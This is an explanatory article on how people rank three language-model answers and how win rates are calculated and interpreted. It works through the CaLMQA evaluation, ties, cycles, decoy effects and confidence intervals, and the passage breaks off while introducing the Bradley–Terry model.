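# Three-way human comparison of model answers: rankings, win rates and coded reasons

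## How a three-way comparison of answers works

A three-way comparison is a method for evaluating language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions that have no single correct answer. A person reads three answers to the same question, each from a different model, ranks them from best to worst and writes down the reason for that order. Researchers collect many of these judgements, calculate the percentage in which each model came first, then sort the written reasons into categories and count how many fall into each.

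The method suits long-form answers, which respond to an open question in a paragraph or more and can be equally good in many different wordings. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a large dataset of human preferences between such answers, count writing them among the main strengths of current language models. This ability is also one of the harder ones to measure.

### Why people do the judging

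A program can check the short answer to "How far is Uranus from Earth?" But nobody can write an answer key that covers every good answer to "Why do young children drop out of school?" One good answer might begin with poverty and another with the distance to the nearest classroom, and both could be true and complete without having a sentence in common.

A common workaround is to have a person write a reference answer and a program count how many words and phrases the model's answer shares with it. ROUGE is a well-known score of this kind. With such a score, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. Suppose the reference reads "The Nifty index started in 1996" (Nifty is an Indian stock index). The wrong answer "The Nifty index started in 1995" matches five of the six words, while the correct answer "It dates from 1996" matches only one.

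Automatic scores also have trouble with longer texts. In *CaLMQA*, a study of long-form answers in 23 languages, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which neither ROUGE nor BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, agreed well with human judgement. They add that scores developed for English may not carry over to other languages. Newer programs that check an answer's facts one by one worked only on English text at the time, and they don't measure whether the answer is complete or readable. Some researchers use a language model as the judge instead, but they have to compare its verdicts with people's to find out whether it judges well.

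Researchers hire annotators to read the answers and judge them, either by scoring or by comparison. In scoring, the annotator marks each answer on a fixed scale, say from "unusable" to "excellent". In comparison, the annotator decides which answers are better than others. Scores indicate how good each answer is in itself, but people use scales differently, and one annotator's "good" may be another's "average". Comparison avoids that problem because a strict annotator and a lenient one can still put the same answers in the same order. However, the order doesn't show how good the answers are, so the top answer of three may still be bad.

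CaLMQA uses both kinds of judgement on the same answers, which makes it a convenient example of the whole procedure.

### The CaLMQA evaluation step by step

Arora and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied how well language models answer "culturally specific" questions. They define these as questions that only people from the cultures tied to a language ask, or that those people are more likely than others to ask. Their 2024 dataset contained 1,471 of them, including "How did the Bujumbura market burn?" from Burundi. As a control, they added 51 "culturally agnostic" questions that could come from anywhere, such as how we know the temperature of the earth's core. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), the later version published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has 51,700 culturally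 specific questions. The human evaluation described here, including all its figures, comes from the 2024 version.

Seven models answered the questions, and a program first checked the answers for text in the wrong language and long stretches of repetition. The program could not judge whether an answer was accurate or useful, so the team used human annotators. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, the team limited this comparison to three models and five languages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus and Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B. All three date from 2024 and newer models have overtaken them, so the result is of interest only for its method.

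The choice of models is a little odd. Arora and colleagues say the human evaluation covered the best-performing models, but they included Mixtral-8x22B, which had answered in the wrong language about a third of the time in the automatic check. They left out GPT-4o, which had done so less than 5% of the time.

The languages were English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi, which is spoken mainly in Burundi. Each language had 10 culturally specific and 10 culturally agnostic questions, for a total of 100 questions and, with three answers to each, 300 answers. The culturally agnostic questions were the same in every language. They came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and were translated from English. Paid speakers translated them into Fijian and Kirundi, while GPT-4-Turbo, one of the three models being compared, translated them into German and Hindi. The annotators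 chose 10 culturally specific questions that they felt confident they could answer. This is sensible, since a person who does not know how a Burundian king got his name cannot judge an explanation of it, but it also means that these questions are not a random sample of the dataset.

The team gave each model only the question, with no instructions about length or style, assuming that people usually ask that way. They set the models to choose the most likely next word at every step, which removes most of the randomness from the output, and collected one answer from each.

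The annotators were native speakers who had already helped collect questions for the dataset. The team found the German and Hindi annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies, and the Fijian and Kirundi annotators on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. One of the paper's authors annotated the English answers. Each language had one annotator, so five people produced all the judgements.

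Annotators began with the guidelines, which included a video tutorial, and then worked through the questions one at a time in a labelling program. The screen showed the question, a reference answer if one existed, and the three model answers, in random order to avoid favouring any model by always listing it first. For culturally agnostic questions, the reference answer was a set of bullet points in English. For culturally specific questions, it was an answer from a web forum or, in Kirundi, one that a native speaker had written for the project. The culturally specific Fijian questions had no reference answer, so annotators had to rely on their own knowledge.

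The annotator then took each answer in turn and did the following:

1. marked the mistakes in the text, including slips of grammar, as minor or major;
2. recorded whether the answer was in the language of the question, wholly, partly or not at all;
3. judged its factual accuracy (no issues, minor issues or major issues);
4. judged on the same scale whether it left out anything important;
5. commented on its overall quality;
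6. rated it as excellent, good, average, poor or unusable.

Once all three answers had been through these steps, the annotator ranked them from best to worst and explained the ranking in free text.

Because annotators rank the answers after spending half an hour looking for errors and omissions, their ranking is a different kind of judgement from picking a favourite at a glance. The ranking probably follows the ratings closely, but it also has to separate answers with equal ratings. The English annotator, for example, found the content of all three answers to one question equally good and ranked them by structure.

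Annotators spent roughly 20 to 40 minutes on each question, or about 33 to 67 hours on the whole evaluation. They earned $7.50 a question, which is about $11 to $22 an hour, plus $8 for reading the guidelines. For 20 questions, that comes to $158 per language. The total was about $720, including Upwork's fees. This is a small budget by the standards of the field, but it paid for only 100 rankings.

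### The result

GPT-4-Turbo took first place in 55% of the comparisons, Claude-3-Opus in 36% and Mixtral-8x22B in 9%. Arora and colleagues call these figures win rates, but "first-place share" is more exact because the figures don't depend on which model came second.

The team then read the explanations and sorted the reasons for each first place into three groups: content (such as completeness, explanation and detail), language and format (fluency, structure and brevity), and factuality and relevance (correctness and whether the answer addressed the question). One explanation could give several reasons, so the 100 first places produced 143 mentions.

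| Model | First-place share | Content | Language and format | Factuality and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 55% | 51 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 36% | 22 | 18 | 12 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 9% | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Content is the most common reason, with 76 of the 143 mentions, and it accounts for much of GPT-4-Turbo's lead. For example, the Hindi annotator ranked GPT-4-Turbo's explanation of the card game Teen Patti first because it covered everything a beginner would need to know.

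GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Claude-3-Opus was larger on the culturally specific questions than on the culturally agnostic ones. On the culturally specific questions, explanations in favour of GPT-4-Turbo contain 48 reasons, against 17 for Claude-3-Opus. On the culturally agnostic questions, the counts are 34 and 35. These are counts of reasons mentioned, not first places, but the ratings show a similar pattern. Arora and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two models only on the culturally specific questions.

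The ratings put the models in the same overall order as the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo received the highest rating for 59% of its answers, Claude-3-Opus for 43% and Mixtral-8x22B for 15%. The lowest rating went to 38% of Mixtral-8x22B's answers, 8% of Claude-3-Opus's and 5% of GPT-4-Turbo's.

The Kirundi answers show why it helps to have both. On the 10 culturally specific questions in that language, the annotator found factual problems in all 30 answers, and major ones in 25. Some answers were about Rwanda and written in Kinyarwanda, a closely related language. The annotator still had to rank them, so each question had a winner. One GPT-4-Turbo answer came first because it was at least relevant, although the annotator noted that it was not specific to Burundi. That win counts as much toward the first-place share as the win for the perfect explanation of Teen Patti.

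It is therefore unclear how much to read into the 55%. With three answers to rank, a model would come first by chance a third of the time rather than half, and its share also depends on its two rivals. One rival, Mixtral-8x22B, was often a weak competitor, since 22 of its 100 answers were not in the language of the question. The coded reasons record only what annotators said had decided the ranking, and length or layout may sway a reader who then writes about completeness. Five other people might also have ranked the same 300 answers differently, and with one annotator per language, there is no way to tell from the data how differently. For this reason, Arora and colleagues decline to compare the models language by language.

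## Ranking three answers compared with judging two at a time

CaLMQA's annotators saw all three answers together and ranked them. If Arora and colleagues had asked for less than a full ranking, or shown the answers two at a time, the results would have contained different information and taken a different amount of time to collect.

### Four ways to compare three answers

In the simplest task, the annotator picks the best of three answers, A, B and C. A vote for A shows that the annotator prefers A to both B and C, but does not show which of B and C they prefer.

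A full ranking fills that gap. The order A, B, C gives researchers three two-answer results, called implied pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. CaLMQA's 100 rankings contain 300 implied pairs, 100 for each pairing of models. These provide less evidence than 300 separate judgements, because once an annotator has put A over B and B over C, A over C follows.

Judges can also name just the best and worst answers, a method called best-worst scaling. With three answers, this gives the full ranking, since the remaining one must be in the middle. The method saves work with longer lists. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) points out that with four items, the two choices settle the order in five of the six pairs.

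Finally, the annotator can judge A against B, B against C, and A against C as three separate tasks.

| Task | Possible results without ties | Pairs settled | Answers to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank all three | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Name the best and the worst | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge each pair separately | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The last column matters because reading takes up most of the time. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed online workers who compared web pages. A forced choice between two pages took 34 seconds on average, including less than 2 seconds for the choice itself. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took much longer to choose between two long responses, at 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. Also marking the passages they liked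 and disliked added only 36 seconds.

At seven minutes per pair, comparing three pairs separately would take 21 minutes if the annotator reread every answer each time. Ranking the three answers together requires half as much reading, but the annotator has to keep three long answers in mind and will probably reread some of them.

Ranking several outputs at once predates chatbots. The annual machine translation contest WMT used to have people rank five translations of a sentence at a time, which gives ten implied pairs. OpenAI did something similar in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and trained on the implied pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) note in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that most developers have since collected only choices between two answers.

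### Cycles

Judging three answers two at a time has eight possible results, while ranking them has only six. The two extra results are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. A ranking can't contain a cycle because one answer has to go first, and in a cycle every answer loses to another.

*ELSPR* (2025), a study of language models as judges, gives two reasons why cycles arise. Sometimes the differences are too small to notice reliably. In other cases each answer has a different strength. Suppose three answers come out like this:

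- on accuracy, A is best, then B, then C;
- on completeness, B is best, then C, then A;
- on clarity, C is best, then A, then B.

An annotator who prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the same annotator has to rank all three together, the ranking must contradict one of those preferences, and it will look the same as a ranking made without any conflict.

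If coin flips decided all three comparisons, they would produce a cycle a quarter of the time (two of the eight possible results). Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges compared search results, and 99% of the sets of three had no cycles. That figure may be too optimistic for long answers, because search results can differ in obvious ways, such as when one is about the wrong topic.

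The evidence is less direct for people judging model answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate-level annotators compare six answers to each question in pairs, with every pair shown in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of different strength, and for 33.2% when one model had written them all. Different people saw the two orders, so these figures mix disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person.

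Losing the cycles isn't necessarily bad. Feng and colleagues suspected that AI judges were changing their criteria from pair to pair, so they had the judges write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%. Seeing all three answers together might also help people stick to one standard, though that is a guess.

### Forced rankings and ties

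In a forced ranking, the annotator must order all three answers, even if two seem equally good. Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings from 6 to 13: the 6 strict orders, 3 with a tie for first place, 3 with a tie for last, and 1 with all three tied.

People use ties when they can. Annotators in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could decline to choose between two chatbot responses, and did so 20% of the time. Workers in Hui and Berberich's study called two web pages equivalent in 39% of judgements.

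Those ties made the results less consistent. Hui and Berberich collected at least three judgements of every pair and combined them into one verdict. With forced choices, 96% of the sets of three pages had a consistent order, compared with 75% when ties were allowed. Chance explains part of this gap, since purely random verdicts would be consistent 75% of the time with two options and 48% with three. Most of the inconsistency came from sets with two or more ties, only 32% of which were consistent. This can happen when A seems equal to B, and B to C, but the difference between A and C is just large enough to notice.

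Forced rankings therefore give tidier data, but some of the tidiness is artificial. An annotator who can't separate two answers has to use a tiebreaker, as CaLMQA's English annotator did with structure, and the totals don't show how close the choice was.

### The effect of a third answer

Implied pairs can stand in for separate pairs only if people would order A and B the same way with or without C on the screen. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, state it in terms of probabilities. If P(A | A, B) is the probability that a random person picks A from A and B, then

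P(A | A, B) / P(B | A, B) = P(A | A, B, C) / P(B | A, B, C)

In other words, adding C may take votes from both A and B, but it must leave the ratio between them unchanged.

The condition can fail without anyone changing their mind. For example, 60 of 100 annotators might prefer detailed answers and 40 might prefer short ones. A and C are detailed and almost identical, and B is short. If the annotators compare only A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If they rank all three, the 60 who prefer detail split evenly between A and C, so B comes top with 40 first places to 30 each for A and C, although most annotators like it least. Xu and colleagues use the same proportions to show how a near-duplicate can mislead a system that learns from people's choices.

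A full ranking avoids this problem if researchers use the pairwise preferences it implies. All 60 people still put A above B, so that pair remains 60 to 40. First-place shares, such as GPT-4-Turbo's 55% in CaLMQA, are still vulnerable, because two of the three models could have split first places between them if they had written in a similar style.

The attraction effect is harder to deal with because it changes how a person orders A and B. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described it in 1982. In their design, one group chooses between two options, and another group also sees a third, which is worse than one of the two in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. Hardly anyone should want the third option, but adding it makes the option that clearly beats it more popular. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) uses this design to test language models. *Maximin Safety*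 (2015) gives a well-known example in which people could keep $6 or trade it for a Cross pen. Adding an inferior option raised the share who chose the pen from 36% to 46%, whereas a split vote could only have lowered it.

The same thing could happen with answers to "Why do young children drop out of school?" Suppose A covers six causes in dense prose, B covers two very clearly, and C covers four in prose even denser than A's. A beats C on both coverage and clarity, but B beats C only on clarity.

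An annotator might add up each answer's places on the two criteria, counting clarity 1.2 times as much as coverage, and prefer the answer with the lowest total. With only A and B, B wins with 3.2 to A's 3.4. Adding C moves B from second to third on coverage, so under the same rule A wins with 3.4 to B's 4.2. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) sets out a formal model in which the effect arises in much the same way, because the options' places on each attribute change.

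No published study appears to have tested the attraction effect on people ranking model answers. The closest evidence comes from search results. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Eickhoff in which paid assessors saw one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. If one of the irrelevant documents was clearly worse, assessors tended to rate the other irrelevant one as more relevant. Chen and colleagues also analysed 2,685 search queries themselves. People were more likely to click on a document, and found it more useful, when the results also included a similar but much worse one. The data came from logs of ordinary searches, so other differences between the documents may explain some of the effect.

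A third answer does not always help the one it resembles. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI model that chooses from a list of options. Adding an option changed the odds between the original ones, and a similar option drew support away from the one it resembled.

A simple direct test on model answers would be to have one group compare A with B, have another rank A, B and C, and check whether A beat B equally often in both. Without that test, it's hard to say whether including Mixtral-8x22B affected how people ranked GPT-4-Turbo against Claude-3-Opus. Mixtral's answers in the wrong language were probably worse than both other models' answers, in which case the attraction effect would not clearly favour either.

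### Comparing against scoring

Scoring is widespread despite the appeal of comparison. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods for generated text, cites a count of 147 studies, 82 of which used rating scales.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise judgement on legal work. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks at three levels of quality, by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as depth and precision. They could then check the judgements against the intended order. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) or judged the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The 51 lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task and produced 1,539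 rubric scores and 1,530 pair judgements. The pair judgements form 510 complete sets of three, any of which could contain a cycle. The data are public, so other researchers could count the cycles.

Comparison recovered the intended order far better than rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements for each task and measured how well the resulting order matched the intended one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling makes the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement, because many slightly reliable choices can combine into a reliable order. Individually, the lawyers' choices favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for their rubric scores and 50% by chance. Comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per judgement against 4.73 for rubrics.

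But the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To test the effect of length, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further judgements. The lawyers saw pairs they had judged before, but with the weaker answer replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues then assumed that length had helped the excellent answer in the first round as much as it hurt it in the second. On that assumption, the whole fall in its win rate came from length, and length had added half that amount, 13.3 percentage points, to its original win rate. The answer had originally won 20.3 points more often than chance, so about 66% of its advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%. It also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased,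 since a longer legal answer may be better because it covers more.

With length balanced, the excellent answer's estimated win rate under the same model is 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. This comparison is loose because the two figures cover different sets of pairs and the rubric figure isn't corrected for length. Still, it suggests that the advantage of comparing may be much smaller when the better answer isn't also the longer one. Different rubrics might also narrow the gap, since with these, answers from different levels received the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time.

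Dsouza and Kovatchev found that annotators agreed about as often when they rated responses individually as when they compared them in pairs. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two annotators for each pair. The annotators rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better of the two or neither. The two annotators made the same choice for 59% of the pairs, and their ratings implied the same choice for 54%. The gap almost disappeared when the results were corrected for chance agreement.

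Annotators' direct choices matched their own ratings for only 60% of the pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the two tasks, but in 12% of cases the annotator had rated one response higher and chosen the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that rating and choosing may measure different things.

The two studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev had no intended order to recover, so they measured agreement, but two people can agree in preferring the worse answer. Yang and colleagues had an intended order, but it was almost the same as ranking the answers by length.

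*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests why it can be worth collecting both comparisons and ratings. In the study, 15 experts rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. They agreed more closely on the order when they compared the paintings (0.795, where 1 is complete agreement) than when they rated them (0.697). But the comparisons couldn't show how good the paintings were, so the team used the ratings to set the scale. In all three studies, people compared two items at a time, so it is uncertain whether ranking three long answers together would work as well.

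## What a win rate means with three answers

To compare models over many questions, researchers have to turn the rankings into one number per model, which they can do in several ways. Papers often call the result a "win rate" regardless of the method, although 55% can be impressive on one measure and ordinary on another.

### Three measures

Suppose annotators have produced N rankings of models A, B and C. The common measures are:

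first-place share of A = (rankings with A first) / N

pairwise win rate of A over B = (rankings with A above B) / N

mean rank of A = (sum of A's places) / N

| Measure | Best possible | Worst possible | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-place share | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Pairwise win rate | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean rank | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The last column gives the values expected if annotators ranked the answers at random. The chance level of a first-place share depends on the number of answers. It is 25% for the experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where 530 people each ranked four chatbots.

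In CaLMQA, GPT-4-Turbo came first in 55% of comparisons, about 1.65 times the 33% expected by chance with three answers. Claude-3-Opus's 36% is also slightly above chance. A reader who mistook these figures for pairwise win rates would compare them with 50% and conclude that GPT-4-Turbo had barely beaten its rivals and that Claude-3-Opus had lost badly.

First-place shares also limit the pairwise win rates. GPT-4-Turbo was above Claude-3-Opus in all 55 rankings that it won, and below it in all 36 that Claude-3-Opus won. Its win rate over Claude-3-Opus must lie between 55% and 64%, depending on how the two were ordered in the nine rankings that Mixtral-8x22B won. By the same reasoning, the win rate over Mixtral-8x22B is between 55% and 91% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 36% and 91% for Claude-3-Opus. Claude-3-Opus's win rate over Mixtral-8x22B could therefore be below 50%, even though Claude-3-Opus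 came first four times as often.

### Ties

The usual rule counts a tie as half a win. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), an AI company's technical report on its model of that name, gives it as:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

If a tie counts as half a win, a model A with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses against model B has a win rate of 60%. Under this rule, A's win rate over B and B's over A always add up to 100%.

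Other rules give different figures for the same results, so a paper that allows ties needs to state its rule. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of AI systems that play judges questioning lawyers, also calculates a "strict" win rate, which gives no credit for ties. In the example, that would be 50%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties, which would give 50 wins out of 80, or 62.5%.

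Counting ties as half a win can also hide bad answers. In *Video2World* (2026), which compares AI coding agents that build interactive scenes from videos, people could judge two results equivalent or both poor, and either verdict gave each side half a win. The study separately reports the number of "both poor" verdicts, which made up 68 of the 243 valid judgements (28%).

When three answers are ranked, two that tie for first can each get half a first place and a rank of 1.5. If all three tie, each gets a third of a first place and a rank of 2.

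### How mean rank follows from win rates

An answer's place is one more than the number of answers above it. If A beats both others, it is first; if it beats one, it is second; if it beats neither, it is third. Without ties, then, A's place is always 3 minus the number of answers it beats. Averaging over all the rankings gives:

mean rank of A = 3 − (win rate of A over B) − (win rate of A over C)

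Here the win rates are fractions, such as 0.6 for 60%. The formula also works with ties if each tie counts as half a win and tied answers share their places as described above.

*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (2026), a survey published in *JMIR Formative Research*, illustrates the formula. The researchers took patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply and put them to GPT-4 and Meta AI, both since overtaken by newer models. They then asked 52 physicians to rank the two AI answers and the forum physician's answer, presented in random order and without saying who wrote them. Each physician ranked answers to three questions, which should give 156 rankings, but the study reports 150 and does not explain the difference.

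GPT-4's answer beat the physician's in 118 of the 150 rankings (78.7%) and Meta AI's in 86 (57.3%). Its mean rank should therefore be 3 − 0.787 − 0.573 = 1.64. The study reports 1.63, and one ranking could account for the difference.

The study does not give the third win rate, for Meta AI over the physician, but the formula recovers it. Meta AI's mean rank was 1.83, and its win rate over GPT-4 was 100% − 57.3% = 42.7%. So:

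win rate of Meta AI over the physician = 3 − 1.83 − 0.427 = 0.743

That is about 74%, or 111 or 112 of the 150 rankings. Starting from the physician's mean rank of 2.53 gives the same answer.

The reported standard deviations, which measure how much each source's places varied, make it possible to estimate the first-place shares as well:

first-place share = (SD² + (mean rank − 2) × (mean rank − 3)) / 2

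This works because (place − 2) × (place − 3) equals 2 for a first place and 0 for a second or third, so its average is twice the first-place share. GPT-4's standard deviation was 0.68, which gives a first-place share of about 48%. The shares for Meta AI and the physician are about 36% and 16%. GPT-4 came first in slightly less than half the rankings but ranked above each rival in more than half.

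### When the measures disagree

The three measures can also disagree about which model is best. Suppose 100 annotators produce these rankings:

- 40 rank the models A, B, C;
- 35 rank them B, C, A;
- 25 rank them C, B, A.

A has the most first places, 40 to B's 35 and C's 25. But the other 60 annotators all rank A last, so it loses to both B and C by 60 to 40. B beats C by 75 to 25. A also has the worst mean rank, at 2.20, compared with 2.15 for C and 1.65 for B. As in the earlier example of a split vote, the annotators who rank A last split their first places between B and C.

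B is a Condorcet winner, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines as an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. A model with more than half of the first places is always a Condorcet winner, because it ranks above every rival in more than half of the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo is therefore the Condorcet winner in CaLMQA. A model with the largest share of first places but less than half might not be one, so a study has to report the pairwise win rates too.

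Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If the last 25 annotators in the example swap their second and third choices, the rankings become:

- 40 rank the models A, B, C;
- 35 rank them B, C, A;
- 25 rank them C, A, B.

The first-place shares stay the same, but now A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The group's preferences form a cycle, although every annotator gave a consistent order. The mean ranks are 1.95 for A, 1.90 for B and 2.15 for C, so B ranks best on average even though A beats it head to head.

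Full rankings prevent cycles within one person's judgement of three answers, but the totals can still contain cycles simply because people want different things. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each task in pairs, and found that its own verdicts formed cycles in 64% of the programming tasks and 38% of the mathematics tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some apparent contradictions in a language model's choices may arise the way cycles in the totals do, from adding together several orderings that are each consistent.

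Mean ranks and first-place shares can hide a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle made by three equal groups of people. If one group ranks the models A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B, every model has a first-place share of one third and a mean rank of 2, the same figures that random ranking would produce. Yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

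With only three models, such cycles should be uncommon. Three annotators who each rank at random can produce 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12 (5.6%) form a cycle. The figure rises to about 8.8% for a very large group of annotators, and it is lower when one model is clearly better. But Liu and colleagues proved that, under a common model of how people's rankings vary, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

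### How uncertain a win rate is

Another 100 rankings would give GPT-4-Turbo a somewhat different first-place share. If all the rankings were independent, the standard error of a share p would be:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the share. For 55 out of 100, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points and the interval runs from about 45% to 65%. The whole interval is above 33%, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. But the interval includes 50%, so the data don't show whether GPT-4-Turbo would come first more than half the time.

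Comparing its 55 first places with Claude-3-Opus's 36 requires a different calculation, because only one model can place first in each ranking. An exact test leaves out the nine rankings that Mixtral-8x22B won and treats the other 91 as coin flips. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 55 to 36 about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), slightly above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

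This test covers only first places, but the head-to-head result also depends on the nine rankings the test leaves out. The first-place shares don't show which model ranked higher in those nine. If Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-4-Turbo in all of them, GPT-4-Turbo won by 55 to 45 (p ≈ 0.37). If GPT-4-Turbo ranked higher in all of them, it won by 64 to 36 (p ≈ 0.007).

The ratings provide stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the annotators' five-point ratings and found that GPT-4-Turbo scored higher than Claude-3-Opus (p = 0.008). The statistical model accounts for some annotators being stricter than others, but not for an annotator particularly liking one language model's style or for several ratings depending on the same question.

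#### Why 300 implied pairs are not 300 observations

Treating CaLMQA's 300 implied pairs as separate observations would make the results look more certain than they are. In random rankings, A beats C half the time, but among the rankings where A beats B, A beats C two thirds of the time, because an answer that beats one other is more likely to be ranked first.

If the rankings are random, the results of A against B and A against C have a correlation of 1/3, so A's 200 implied pairs carry as much information about its average win rate as 150 independent judgements. Treating them as 200 independent judgements makes the standard error about 13% too small. A single pairwise win rate, such as A over B, does not have this problem because each ranking contributes only one result to it.

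#### Rankings by the same person or on the same question

Even whole rankings may not be independent. An annotator who likes bullet points may repeatedly favour the same model. Judgements of the same question are also related. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on ranking AI models, points out that they share the question's difficulty and may concern the same answers.

CaLMQA has both problems, because each annotator produced 20 rankings and the culturally agnostic questions were the same in all five languages. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. If every annotator gives m rankings, and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two rankings by the same annotator, clustering multiplies the variance by:

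1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Even a low correlation matters when each annotator contributes many rankings. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the variance nearly doubles, so 100 rankings give only about as much information as 51 independent ones. GPT-4-Turbo's interval would widen from 45–65% to about 41–69%. The 0.05 is only illustrative, and the calculation doesn't account for the shared questions.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. Seven annotators each read 20 pairs of short stories, one by GPT-5 and one by GPT-4o, and chose the better story in each pair. GPT-5 won 60% of the 140 votes. If the votes were independent, the interval would be about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would be significantly ahead. After allowing for differences between annotators and between story pairs, the researchers reported an interval of 43% to 78%, so GPT-5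 could even be clearly behind. Across all the comparisons, which also included DeepSeek's models, one annotator chose the story from the newer "reasoning" model 37% of the time and another 80%.

The physician survey treated its 150 rankings as independent and gave GPT-4's mean rank an interval of 1.52 to 1.74. Clustering by physician makes less difference here because each physician supplied only about three rankings. Even if each physician's three rankings were identical, the interval would run only from about 1.44 to 1.82, which is still better than the chance level of 2. Clustering by question could matter more, since the rankings covered at most 20 or 30 questions (the study gives both numbers). The survey's regional results are much weaker. For example, Meta AI's slight lead in Europe comes from a single physician.

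#### Resampling by cluster

A common way to allow for clusters is the cluster bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with different people. To apply it to annotators, researchers do the following:

1. draw annotators at random from the original group, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before;
2. include every ranking by each annotator drawn, and include them twice if the annotator comes up twice;
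3. calculate the win rate again;
4. repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Because each ranking stays whole, the method also accounts for the dependence between the pairs a ranking implies. To account for shared questions, researchers draw questions instead of annotators and include every ranking of each question drawn. In CaLMQA, drawing a culturally agnostic question would mean including its rankings from all five languages. In their study of lawyers, Yang and colleagues drew annotators first, then drew from each annotator's judgements, and did this 2,000 times.

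The conclusion can depend on what the bootstrap resamples. The study of short stories tested 18 results, one for each combination of model pairing and question about the stories. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, 10 of the 18 intervals excluded 50%. When they resampled the annotators, only 5 did. A statistical model that accounted for variation in both story pairs and annotators also gave 5. Researchers who can't fit such a model can run the bootstrap both ways and report the wider interval.

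The bootstrap doesn't help much with very few annotators. CaLMQA's five annotators allow only 126 different resamples, and intervals based on so few clusters tend to be too narrow. Each annotator also worked in a different language, so a difference between two annotators might come from how well the models write German and Kirundi. Separating annotator effects from language effects would require more annotators per language.

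### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

In a larger evaluation, annotators can't see every model side by side. With 10 models, there are 120 possible sets of three, and a model that often appears with weak rivals will have a flattering win rate. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating a strength for each model from all the results together. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then:

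P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

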